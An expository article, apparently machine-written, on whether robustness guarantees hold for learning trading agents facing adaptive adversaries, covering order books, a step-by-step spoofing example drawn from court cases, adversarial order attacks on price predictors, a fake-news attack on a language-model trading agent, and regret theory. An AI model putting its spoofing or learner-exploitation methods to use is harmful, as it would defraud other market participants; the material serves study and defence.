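# Robustness of trading agents against adversaries that learn in the same market

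## Markets, learning traders and robustness guarantees

A trading agent is a computer program that decides on its own when to buy and sell on a financial market. Many of these agents learn by changing their behaviour in response to past prices, orders or profits. This helps them adapt, but it also lets other traders influence them, because those traders produce the prices and orders the agents learn from.

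In machine learning, a robustness guarantee is a proved limit on how badly a system can do against any adversary in a stated class. The usual guarantee covers an adversary who makes one small change to a model's input, such as altering a few pixels in a picture. In a market, the adversary is another trader, who places orders, risks money, sees how prices respond and tries again. How much of the guarantee still holds in this setting depends partly on how trading works.

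### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit Order Books*, a survey of the field. The order book is the public list of unfilled buy and sell offers at each price. Suppose the book for some stock looks like this:

| Price | Shares to buy | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
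| $40.04 | | 700 |
| $40.03 | | 500 |
| $40.02 | | 300 |
| $40.00 | 300 | |
| $39.99 | 500 | |
| $39.98 | 700 | |

The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, here $40.00. The ask is the lowest price anyone will accept, here $40.02. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid price is the point halfway, $40.01. Prices move in steps of one cent, called the tick.

An arriving order either waits in the book or trades at once. If someone offers to buy 200 shares at $40.01, no seller accepts that price, so the offer joins the book as a limit order. It becomes the best bid, and the mid price rises to $40.015. If someone instead starts from the original book in the table and buys 400 shares immediately with a market order, they get 300 shares at $40.02 and 100 at $40.03. Nothing remains for sale at $40.02, so the ask rises to $40.03 and the mid price also rises to $40.015.

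Price impact is the change in price that a trade or order causes. Both orders here had an impact of half a cent, although only one led to a trade. A trader can normally cancel a waiting order at any time before it fills.

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers. The SEC's *Market Maker*, a page for investors from the US securities regulator, defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. In the example, a market maker might bid for 300 shares at $40.00 and offer 300 at $40.02. If both orders fill, the firm earns two cents a share, or $6.

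A market maker can lose money when it trades with someone who knows more. If news is about to lift the stock to $40.10, an informed buyer takes the 300 shares at $40.02, and the market maker has sold them for $24 too little, which wipes out the earnings of four round trips. This loss is called adverse selection. Gould and colleagues list it among the reasons market makers charge a spread, along with the risk of ending up with unwanted shares. A market maker therefore has good reason to look for early signs of where the price is going and to move its quotes when it sees one.

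The book itself is one such sign. A common measure is the imbalance between the queues at the two best prices:

I = (shares to buy at the bid − shares for sale at the ask) / (the sum of the two)

It runs from −1, when nearly all the shares are for sale, to +1, when nearly all are wanted. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested how well it predicts the next move of the mid price. They took ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014, sampled the imbalance at random moments between price changes, and fitted a curve for the probability that the next move is upward:

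P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x₀ + x₁I))

For Microsoft, whose shares then traded between about $35 and $50, the fitted values were x₀ = 0.01 and x₁ = 2.49. In the example book the imbalance is zero, and the curve gives roughly even odds of a rise. If the queue at the bid grows from 300 to 900 shares, the imbalance becomes 0.5 and the probability of a rise increases to 78%. With the values for Google, whose shares cost hundreds of dollars, the same imbalance gives only 57%. A one-cent tick is a large step for a cheap share, so long queues build up at each price and their lengths are more informative.

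On data held back from the fitting, the curves improved on coin-flip forecasts of the probability by about 20–30% for the cheap stocks and 2–6% for the expensive ones. The signal is real, and for some stocks it is strong. But the curves describe the mix of orders that traders sent to Nasdaq in 2014, so they are no guide to a day when someone fills the buy queue so that other traders will see the orders.

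### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. In *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), a ruling on precious-metals traders, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit breaks spoofing into four steps, which the book above can illustrate. Suppose a trader owns 200 shares and could sell them immediately for $40.00 each, but would like $40.01.

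1. The trader places the real order, an offer to sell 200 shares at $40.01. It is now the best offer on the sell side.
2. The trader adds bids for 3,000 shares at $39.99, one tick below the best bid. The 300 shares wanted at $40.00 shield these spoof orders, since anyone selling into the book trades with those first.
3. Other traders react. Before the spoof orders, the buy side made up 47% of all the shares on display, and now it makes up 73%. A program that treats this as demand raises its forecast of the price. A buyer who had been waiting at $40.00 pays $40.01 to avoid missing the rise, and the real order fills.
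4. The trader cancels the 3,000 bids.

The gain is only one cent a share, or $2, but it takes a fraction of a second and the trader can repeat it. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one such cycle in copper futures. Coscia offered a small lot at 32755 (in the exchange's units, where one tick is 5) and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750 until the small lot sold. Then he did the reverse. He bid for five contracts at 32750, placed sell orders for 184 contracts above that price, bought his five and cancelled the sell orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick per contract. Over about ten weeks he repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. The programmer who built the software testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean getting "a reaction from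 the other algorithms".

In choosing where to place spoof orders, a spoofer has to weigh their effect on the price against the risk that they fill. With the real sell order in place, the example book has 300 shares to buy and 200 for sale at the best prices, and the Microsoft curve gives a 62% chance of a rise. Adding the bids for 3,000 shares at $40.00 would raise that chance to 90%, but the next large seller could fill them. To gain $2, the spoofer would risk having to buy 3,000 unwanted shares, worth about $120,000.

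Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argue that spoofers therefore place their orders deeper in the book, at a distance that balances the effect on the price against the risk of a fill. Spoof orders at $39.99 don't change the imbalance at the best prices, so they mislead only traders who look deeper in the book. These orders may still have a strong effect, since Fabre and Challet cite earlier work in which volume away from the best price could move prices more than volume close to it.

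The risk that a spoof order fills can be small in practice. In the precious-metals case, an expert examined 100 episodes of trading by one defendant, Gregg Smith, and found that 0.18% of the contracts in his spoof orders filled, compared with 79.11% of the contracts in his genuine orders.

Spoofing depends on other traders reading the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a market in which some traders do and others don't. Those who ignore the book set prices from their own estimate of what the asset is worth, and no spoofer can fool them. The others learn from the book which prices are likely to be accepted, and spoofing works on them. Ignoring the book is therefore a complete defence against spoofing, but a trader who does so loses the information in everyone else's genuine orders.

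Genuine orders are hard to tell from spoof orders because traders routinely cancel orders. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and the futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), exempts cancellations made in a good-faith attempt to trade. Because the offence depends on intent, two traders can send identical orders when only one of them is spoofing.

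### How a trading program learns

Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program arrives at its own strategy through trial and error. The designer specifies a set of states, which are the situations the program can tell apart (say a buy-heavy, a balanced or a sell-heavy book), and a set of actions (quote a narrow spread, quote a wide one, withdraw). After each action comes a reward, here the profit or loss. In Q-learning, the common version that the economist Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, uses for simulated traders, the program keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. This Q-value is a running estimate of the payoff from taking that action in that state. The program usually picks the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes tries another, less and less often as the estimates improve. After each step it updates one entry:

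new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the best Q-value in the next state]

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward. The number α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and γ sets how much later profits count. Suppose a market-making program has a Q-value of 1.0 for quoting a narrow spread in a buy-heavy book, and then loses 4 on that quote. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a best Q-value of 2.0 in the next state, the Q-value falls to 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1.8) = 0.68.

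This formula does not account for why the loss happened. If a spoofer made the book look buy-heavy, the program still lowers the value it assigns to narrow spreads in every buy-heavy book, including those where the demand is real. The spoof orders can therefore continue to have an effect after they are cancelled. Goldstein makes the related point that studying one such algorithm in isolation is not enough, because it learns from an environment made up of other learning algorithms.

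### What a robustness guarantee contains

A robustness guarantee starts from a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can see, do and spend. It names a quantity and puts a bound on it, such as an error rate or a loss of money. And it asserts that the bound holds for all adversaries in this class. In symbols, with 𝒜 for the class and B for the bound:

for every adversary A in 𝒜, loss(system, A) ≤ B

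The "for every" is what separates a guarantee from a test. A thousand failed attacks leave open whether the next one will work.

The Microsoft curve is simple enough to have its own robustness guarantee. It predicts a rise whenever the imbalance is above −0.004. With 300 shares to buy and 200 for sale at the best prices, the imbalance is 0.2. Under a threat model in which an adversary may shift this one input once, by less than 0.2, no shift can turn the prediction from up to down. Researchers compute a similar safe distance for neural networks, called the certified radius, but this takes much more work.

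This guarantee holds but is nearly useless on an exchange, because anyone can reverse the prediction by offering another 103 shares at the ask. The limit of 0.2 is in units of imbalance, and the threat model does not relate it to what a trader would have to pay or risk to exceed it.

Wang and colleagues treat a market as a function that turns a sequence of orders into a price, which makes spoofing a relative of the adversarial example, an input altered to make a trained model fail. They add that a spoofer can influence the model's inputs only by submitting and cancelling orders. Other traders also respond, so behaviour in equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing its strategy alone, is what matters. They write that earlier research on adversarial learning rarely considered this.

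### When the adversary is a trader

The altered picture is a fixed perturbation, which is a bounded change to an input that is chosen once and does not affect the environment that produces later inputs. A trader in the same market is an adaptive adversary, because its next move depends on what the defender has done so far. What does a guarantee "for all adversaries in this class" mean when the adversary profits, pays costs, moves the price and learns?

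Some of these features should help the defender. A trader who has to make money will avoid harmful attacks that are unprofitable. If large sellers arrive often enough to reach the bids at $39.99, the spoof in the example is no longer worth $2, even if nobody's model changes. A class of adversaries limited by the cost of their orders could be smaller than one limited only by perturbation size, and a proof for the smaller class might give a better bound.

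The other features make the class much larger. Each order changes the order book that the next input comes from, and the defender's reaction changes it again. The adversary is therefore a rule that takes the whole history so far, including the defender's moves, and returns the next order, so a single number below some limit can no longer describe it. Bounding the damage at each step is also not enough. In the copper trade, Coscia gained one tick per contract, so a guarantee that capped the loss at one tick per contract would have held, but he still made his $1.4 million by repeating such trades.

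Several kinds of study bear on the question, some coming closer to a "for all" statement than others. Such a statement can be proved as a theorem, but usually for simplified games and particular quantities such as regret. Regret is how much less a learner earned than it would have by always taking the best single action against the same sequence of opposing moves. Economists use market models to work out how prices behave when someone trades strategically against whoever sets them.

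Simulations show how particular learning programs behave in an artificial market, but not how a more capable program would behave. Goldstein uses them because the mathematics of interacting learners is not yet tractable, and argues that the results should carry over to real markets because algorithms cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. That may be true, but the simulated markets are still simplified.

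Detection studies test whether anyone can identify manipulative orders from trading data, and newer experiments use language models as traders. Court cases and official reports describe adversaries with real money at stake, but they cover only those who were caught.

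## Perturbation tests on trading models

Several research groups have applied fixed perturbations, a method from image recognition, to trading models. Their studies show that small changes to the input can easily mislead these models. They also show how much an altered input differs from an order placed by another trader.

### The certified radius

Let f be a trained model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "the price will rise" and "the price will fall", and let x be one input. The fixed-perturbation guarantee is:

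for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = f(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, a single number for the size of a change that may affect many entries of the input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry. The certified radius is the largest ε for which someone has proved the statement at x.

Large neural networks are hard to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by proving the guarantee for a modified version of the model. They make many copies of the input, add random noise to each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, run the model on all of them and take the most common class. If that class comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every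 change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. In an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one pixel by about a third of its range, or a hundred pixels by about 3% each.

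The proof uses the fact that an attacker who changes the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Suppose there are only two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25, and 90% of the original cloud falls in class A. In the worst case, the other 10% all lies on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. The probability of class A after the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches 0.32. This calculation doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, so it applies to any model. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions at radius 0.5 for 49% of the images.

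Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, that the certified radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, so it doesn't show whether the current prediction is right. A program that reads an order book full of spoof orders may wrongly predict a price rise with a large certified radius, which means only that small further changes to the book won't correct the mistake.

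### Small orders that mislead price predictors

The studies of trading models are tests rather than proofs. They search for damaging changes within some limit.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked price predictors trained on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each predictor used one minute of data, summarized as an average price weighted by the shares on offer, to predict whether this average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers tested a linear model, a basic neural network (MLP) and a network that processes the series step by step (LSTM).

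The attacker could add whole shares at the ten best buying and selling prices, and needed enough capital to pay for all the orders if they filled, up to $100,000. The attack followed the model's gradient, which shows how the prediction responds to a small change in each order. For comparison, the researchers also placed orders at random, with a budget of over $2 million. These are the results for Ford:

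| Model | Accuracy | With random orders | With chosen orders | Average capital for the chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so these models were only slightly better than chance before the attack. The attack could push them far below chance because the attacker knew the right answer and steered each prediction away from it. Nvidia was much harder to attack, and the MLP lost only 8 points on it. Nvidia shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less, so even the smallest possible change, adding one share, was relatively large.

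Goldblum and colleagues also measured the attack's cost as the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, excluding fees. The average cost was below $1, but this average mixes gains with losses, because few orders filled and prices moved in the attacker's favour about as often as against. It is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker with $24,000 of orders in the book could lose on a bad day. The test also used a recorded order book, so the attacker's orders could fill but no other trader could respond to them.

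In this first test, the attacker also knew the victim's model and could see the whole minute in advance, which the researchers call entirely unrealistic. They therefore computed fixed sequences of orders that push many inputs towards one chosen prediction, and tried them on new data and other models. A sequence computed on the MLP, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the book, changed 40% of the LSTM's eligible correct predictions to the attacker's target, and 12% of the linear model's. The direct attack had failed more often on the LSTM than on the other two models because the LSTM's gradient was a poor guide for the attacker, so those failures were weak evidence of robustness.

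*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) puts the attacker into a live, though very simple, market. Forty investors and one market maker trade through an order book, and the market maker shifts its quotes towards whichever side has more volume. The attacker has no access to this rule, so it trains its own model to predict the next price move from the 20 best levels on each side. The model's precision is around 70%. The attacker then calculates which changes to the book, within an ℓ∞ limit, would mislead the model most, and converts these changes into one-lot orders. The book holds about 19 lots at each of the best prices.

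Over a million trading rounds across the simulations, the market maker's mean profit fell to 67% of its normal level with the attacker present, and to 71% with a trader who placed the same kind of orders at random. Median profit fell to 92% with the attacker and 95% with the random trader. When Miot applied changes directly to the prediction model, the attacker's changes did far more damage than random noise, but most of that difference disappeared when the changes were converted into orders. The conversion kept only the direction of each change and discarded changes to prices, so a better attacker might do more harm. The attacker also lost about 50,000 on average, in the simulation's units, while the investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000.

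### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests attack stronger models, but in most of them the attacker doesn't trade. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, attacked N-HiTS, a neural network used here to forecast 20 days of share prices from the previous 100. The attacker knew the model and could alter each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price. These changes could double the average slope of the forecasts or flatten it to about zero. A second network trained to spot altered data was right only 52–56% of the time. The study includes no cost for the attack because the attacker changes the data feed. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) had already used this kind of access to mislead three stock prediction models. To produce Luszczynski's inputs, a trader would have to move the actual closing price day after day, which would be far more expensive.

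He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, tested neural networks that decide how many shares to hold to offset the risk of an option. Their attacker alters simulated price paths, subject to a limit on the average change across all paths, so it can make larger changes to the paths where the network is weakest. The hedging loss rose from 1.93 to 2.45 under a limit of 0.1, and to 8.07 under a limit of 0.5. Training on altered paths made the networks more robust. The paper mainly addresses the risk that the model of prices is wrong, so it doesn't matter that the attacker pays nothing to change them.

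Researchers have run similar tests on language-model traders. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) fed one such agent fake news while replaying a month of Nasdaq-100 prices, and its return fell from 11.59% to 5.26%. The replay had no trading fees, and prices did not respond to the agent's trades.

The closest recent work to that of Goldblum and colleagues is by Fabre and Challet, who use a neural network to estimate how adding one order, of a given size and at a given distance from the best price, shifts the expected price move for bitcoin and ether. A trader could really place such an order, but the method considers only a single order and predicts its effect from past data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still describes optimisation-based attacks as a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

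### What changes when the perturbation is an order

A norm measures the size of a change, while a trader's limit is the money at risk, and the two can differ widely. Adding 3,000 shares to the order book at a single price near $40 is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 3,000, measured in shares. Adding 300 shares at each of ten prices near $40 has a norm of only about 949, although both attacks require about $120,000 of capital. A norm limit of 1,000 would exclude the first and allow the second. A norm limit also allows changes that no trader can make at will, such as removing other people's orders. Limiting the money at risk instead usually makes the attacker weaker, because it adds execution risk, the danger that an order fills when the attacker doesn't want it to. But it can also allow low-cost attacks that the norm limit excluded.

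The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the input stays fixed. Suppose a model's prediction is guaranteed to be safe against any change in the order-book imbalance below 0.2, and the book has 300 shares on each side. An attacker who bids for another 100 shares raises the imbalance from 0 to 0.14, which is within the limit. If other programs respond by bidding for 100 more, the imbalance reaches 0.25 and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the attacker's own change was small enough. Such feedback makes an attacker stronger if it can predict how others will respond. It can also hurt the attacker, because the order is a real offer and someone may respond to the false demand by selling the attacker shares.

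Repetition helps the attacker too, as it did in Coscia's copper trades, but the risk grows with the gains. Suppose the spoofer from the earlier example gains $2 per cycle, and the 3,000-share order fills once in 500 cycles. Over 1,000 cycles, the spoofer would earn about $2,000 and could expect to buy 6,000 unwanted shares. An average loss of about 33 cents per share would cancel the gain.

A valid guarantee for a single input holds whether or not the attacker learns, since "every change" includes the one that the best-informed attacker would pick. Test results, however, depend heavily on whether the attacker learns. Miot's attacker never updates its model of the market, and Goldblum and colleagues compute their reusable sequences in advance, so an attacker who watched the responses and adjusted could do better than either. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates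 learns where not to search. The defender's learning causes a separate problem, because a certificate applies to one fixed model and no longer holds once that model updates.

Finally, the guarantee does not account for the attacker's profit. Having to make money limits the attacker and would rule out Miot's attack as it stands. But an unprofitable attack can still do harm. In Miot's market, the market maker's mean profit fell by a third even though the attacker lost money, and someone who also held the investors' positions might have made money overall. Attackers who seek profit also aim for the errors that are most useful to them. Luszczynski targets the slope of the forecast because a larger error does not by itself give an attacker any clear advantage.

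### Attacks spread over time

Suppose the attacker can only distort what an agent observes, without touching the market itself. Even this pure perturbation guarantee needs a new proof once the agent makes a series of decisions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. Their agent adds fresh random noise to every observation before choosing an action. The attacker distorts the observations by amounts ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with a total budget B for the whole episode:

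√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The proof by Cohen and colleagues does not apply when an attacker can base each distortion on earlier noise. Suppose a market maker adds noise to its reading of the order book and then posts a quote. An unusually high quote suggests that the noise pushed the reading up. The attacker can then push the next reading up if the last noise was positive, and down if it was negative. The noise itself is independent from one step to the next, but the attack makes the second reading depend on the first step's noise. The proof requires the attack to shift the joint distribution of the readings by a fixed amount, and this attack also changes the distribution's shape.

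Kumar and colleagues first show that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then compare every adaptive attacker with a very simple one, who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. No adaptive attacker can push the probability of a good result below what the simple one achieves in the worst possible game. The simple attacker only moves the cloud, so the earlier calculation works again. If the agent's total reward exceeds some threshold with probability p when there is no attack, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

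Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This bound has the same form as the one for a single input. An attacker who adapts to revealed noise therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the attack stays within the total budget. The guarantee also applies to total reward, which is closer to what a trader cares about than whether each action stays the same.

The guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer. Suppose σ = 0.25, p = 0.9, and the attacker makes a change of size 0.05 at every step. After four steps, the total is 0.1 and the guaranteed probability is 81%. The probability falls to about 50% after 41 steps and 0.3% after 400. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees in experiments on a pole-balancing task and a single round of the video game Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but they found that the guarantees did not scale to a full game.

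Later work has extended the method. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger certified radius, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives bounds for risk-averse agents. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only what the agent observes, not the true state of the environment.

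The proof for smoothing assumes that anything the attacker's distortion could cause, an unlucky draw of the agent's own noise could also have caused. The proof fails when the attacker places orders, because every trader can see them, while a market maker's noise is private. The noise can blur the market maker's own reading of a spoof order, but a buyer may still see the order and pay a cent more.

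## Theorems on learning against an opponent who adapts

Smoothing protects a model only while the attacker's changes stay within a set limit. Online learning theory lets the opponent make any move, and its theorems compare the learner's earnings with what a simpler strategy would have earned. This suits trading better, since no trader can cap the size of other people's orders. But it is hard to work out what the simpler strategy would have earned against an opponent who reacts.

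### Regret and policy regret

Suppose a learner chooses an action xₜ in each of T rounds. Its payoff uₜ can depend on everything it has done so far, because an adaptive adversary may respond to any of it. Regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single action y:

Regret = max over y of Σ [uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)]

Here y replaces only the current action. The earlier actions, which the adversary responds to, remain the ones the learner really took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could ever earn the amount in this comparison, since the learner would have to play y in secret while the adversary went on reacting to x. They propose policy regret, which replays the whole game with y in every round:

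Policy regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)

Regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose two market makers each quote a wide or a narrow spread. If both quote wide, each earns 3 a round, and if both quote narrow, each earns 1. If only one quotes narrow, it gets all the customers and earns 4 while the other earns nothing. The rival starts wide and then copies the learner's previous quote. A learner who always quotes narrow earns 10,003 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is zero, because narrow was the best reply to each quote the rival actually made. But a learner who always quoted wide would have earned 30,000, so the policy regret is 19,997. Ordinary regret doesn't account for the learner's narrow quotes causing the rival to quote narrow.

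Low-regret algorithms work against any sequence of moves because they don't try to predict the next one. Multiplicative weights, the standard example, keeps a running total Sᵢ of what each action i would have earned so far, and plays action i with probability proportional to e^(ηSᵢ). The rate η sets how strongly it responds to a lead. If some action keeps outperforming the learner, its total pulls ahead and the learner plays it more, so the shortfall can't grow quickly. With m actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most

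(ln m)/η + ηT/2

For two actions, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, this comes to 119, or about 0.012 a round. If η shrinks suitably as T grows, the regret per round goes to zero, and researchers call such an algorithm "no-regret". The proof takes the payoffs in each round as given, wherever they came from, so it covers an adversary who adapts. But it doesn't account for how the learner's own actions affected those payoffs.

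### Universal portfolios

The best-known guarantee of this kind in finance is for the universal portfolio, a strategy that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1991. Its benchmark is an investor who keeps a fixed share of wealth in each asset and rebalances every day. This benchmark can be demanding. Suppose a stock keeps doubling one day and halving the next, while cash stays flat. Holding only the stock or only cash gains nothing in the long run, but an investor who rebalances to half stock and half cash each day multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.75, a gain of 12.5% every two days.

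Cover's investor splits the starting money evenly among all possible fixed mixes and never moves money between them. With two assets, after n days the investor has at least 1/(n + 1) of the wealth of the best mix in hindsight. If b is the share in the first asset, the wealth of a mix is a sum of terms c × bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where c depends only on prices and k is the number of days on which the term uses the first asset's return. Averaging bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all b gives 1/((n + 1)C), where C is the number of ways to choose k days out of n. For any single b it is at most 1/C, because C × bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. Each term in the investor's average is therefore at least 1/(n + 1) of its value for the best mix.

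In logarithms, this is a regret of at most ln(n + 1). After 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, the investor could still be behind by 0.3% a day, so the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. It holds for every price sequence, including one that an adversary picked, provided the investor's trades don't move prices. The investor in the example has to sell each time the stock doubles. A large sale would push the price down, and a trader who expected it could sell first. The benchmark would then be calculated from prices that the investor's own trades had affected, so regret could be low despite the resulting losses.

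### Opponents with long and short memories

Low policy regret would be a better guarantee, but Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can have it against every adaptive adversary. In their proof, the adversary picks an action that the learner takes in round 1 with some positive probability p. If the learner takes it, the adversary makes the learner lose 1 in every later round, whichever actions the learner chooses. Otherwise the learner loses nothing. The expected loss is about pT, while any other fixed action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret grows in proportion to T. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same payoff in any one round. A dealer would be an adversary of this sort if it decided after a single order that a client was too well informed and quoted that client worse prices from then on.

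They also describe an adversary who targets EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took. The adversary runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. Actions with higher probability therefore get higher losses, so EXP3 ends up spreading its probability evenly over the k actions and loses about 1/k a round. A learner who stuck to one action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

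The situation improves if the adversary forgets. Suppose its response depends only on the current action and the last m before it. The learner can then hold each action for a block of τ rounds and pass only the block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary behaves as if the learner had always played this action, which is the comparison that policy regret needs. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

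τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

With EXP3 and a suitable block length, this grows as T^(2/3), so the regret per round still goes to zero. But the bound is much larger than the one on ordinary regret. In a game of a million rounds with two actions, losses between 0 and 1, and an adversary who remembers ten rounds, using blocks of 350 rounds gives a policy regret of at most about 87,000. The bound on EXP3's ordinary regret over the same period is about 3,100.

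A learning trader probably does not count as forgetful. In a Q-learning program with α = 0.1, the weight of one experience falls from 10% to below 1% after 22 more updates of the same entry, but an entry that the program seldom updates can preserve an old experience for a very long time.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. That claim is too strong for zero-sum games, where a bound on ordinary regret limits what even an adaptive opponent can earn.

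### Matching pennies

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every such game has a fair value V, the average payoff per round that the opponent gets when both sides play optimally. Whatever mix of moves the opponent ends up playing, some fixed action of the learner's would have held it to V a round or less. The learner does at least as well as that action, minus its regret. Therefore

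opponent's total ≤ TV + learner's regret

This uses only the moves that the opponent really made, so it doesn't matter how the opponent chose them.

How much of the regret can an opponent turn into profit? Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, work this out for matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the fair value is zero. The learner uses multiplicative weights, and the opponent simply alternates, starting with tails. With η = 0.1, the game goes like this:

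| Round | Opponent shows | Learner's totals (heads, tails) | Learner's chance of heads | Opponent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 0, 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | Heads | 1, −1 | 55% | 0.0997 |
| 3 | Tails | 0, 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | Heads | 1, −1 | 55% | 0.0997 |

After round 1, the learner can see that heads would have won 1 and tails would have lost 1, so it leans towards heads. The opponent then shows heads too. That brings both totals back to zero, and the cycle starts again. For any rate, the learner's chance of heads in the even rounds is e^η/(e^η + e^−η), and the opponent's gain per pair of rounds is

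(e^η − e^−η)/(e^η + e^−η) = tanh(η)

Over T = 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 498 if η = 0.1 and about 50 if η = 0.01. Both are close to the maximum for this game, which is ηT/2 (500 and 50, respectively) according to the results of Assos and colleagues.

The opponent relies only on the learner's tendency to favour whatever would have won the previous round, so it doesn't watch the learner or need to know η. On an exchange, the opponent would also pay spread and fees on each move, which the game leaves out. Costs of more than 0.05 a round would make alternating unprofitable against the faster learner, and 0.005 would be enough against the slower one.

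A low learning rate η makes the learner slow to drop bad actions. If one of its two actions does worse than the other against the opponent's optimal strategy, the opponent can keep playing that strategy and collect about (ln 2)/η while the learner shifts to the better action. This amount is about 7 for η = 0.1 and 69 for η = 0.01. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that both weaknesses affect a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Setting η near 1/√T limits the combined loss, which then grows as √T.

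They also prove that some alternating strategy works in most large games with random payoffs, but the gain they can guarantee is tiny. With three actions on each side, a rate of 0.1 and a common algorithm from the family, it is about 0.001 over 10,000 rounds. They show that the gain keeps growing, but not that it would be large enough to be worth pursuing.

### Whether noise protects the learner

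In the examples so far, the learner's totals are exact and its rate is constant. Real learners often work from noisy estimates and lower their rate as they go. In *No Coin Left Behind*, noise might have been expected to spoil the opponent's timing, so Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, went on to study learners of the same family with random noise in their totals. The opponent knows the payoffs and the learner's update rule, but never sees the noise. Under some conditions on the noise and the rate, they reach three results:

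- An opponent who repeats one fixed strategy earns at most a constant amount, however long the game lasts.
- An opponent who can estimate the learner's average response may be able to exploit where the learner settles. Several of the learner's actions can be equally good replies to the opponent's optimal strategy, and the learner's average choice among them may be one that some other strategy beats. The opponent shifts towards that strategy, slowly enough that the learner hardly moves. Its gain grows at least in proportion to 1/η, where η is the rate in the last round.
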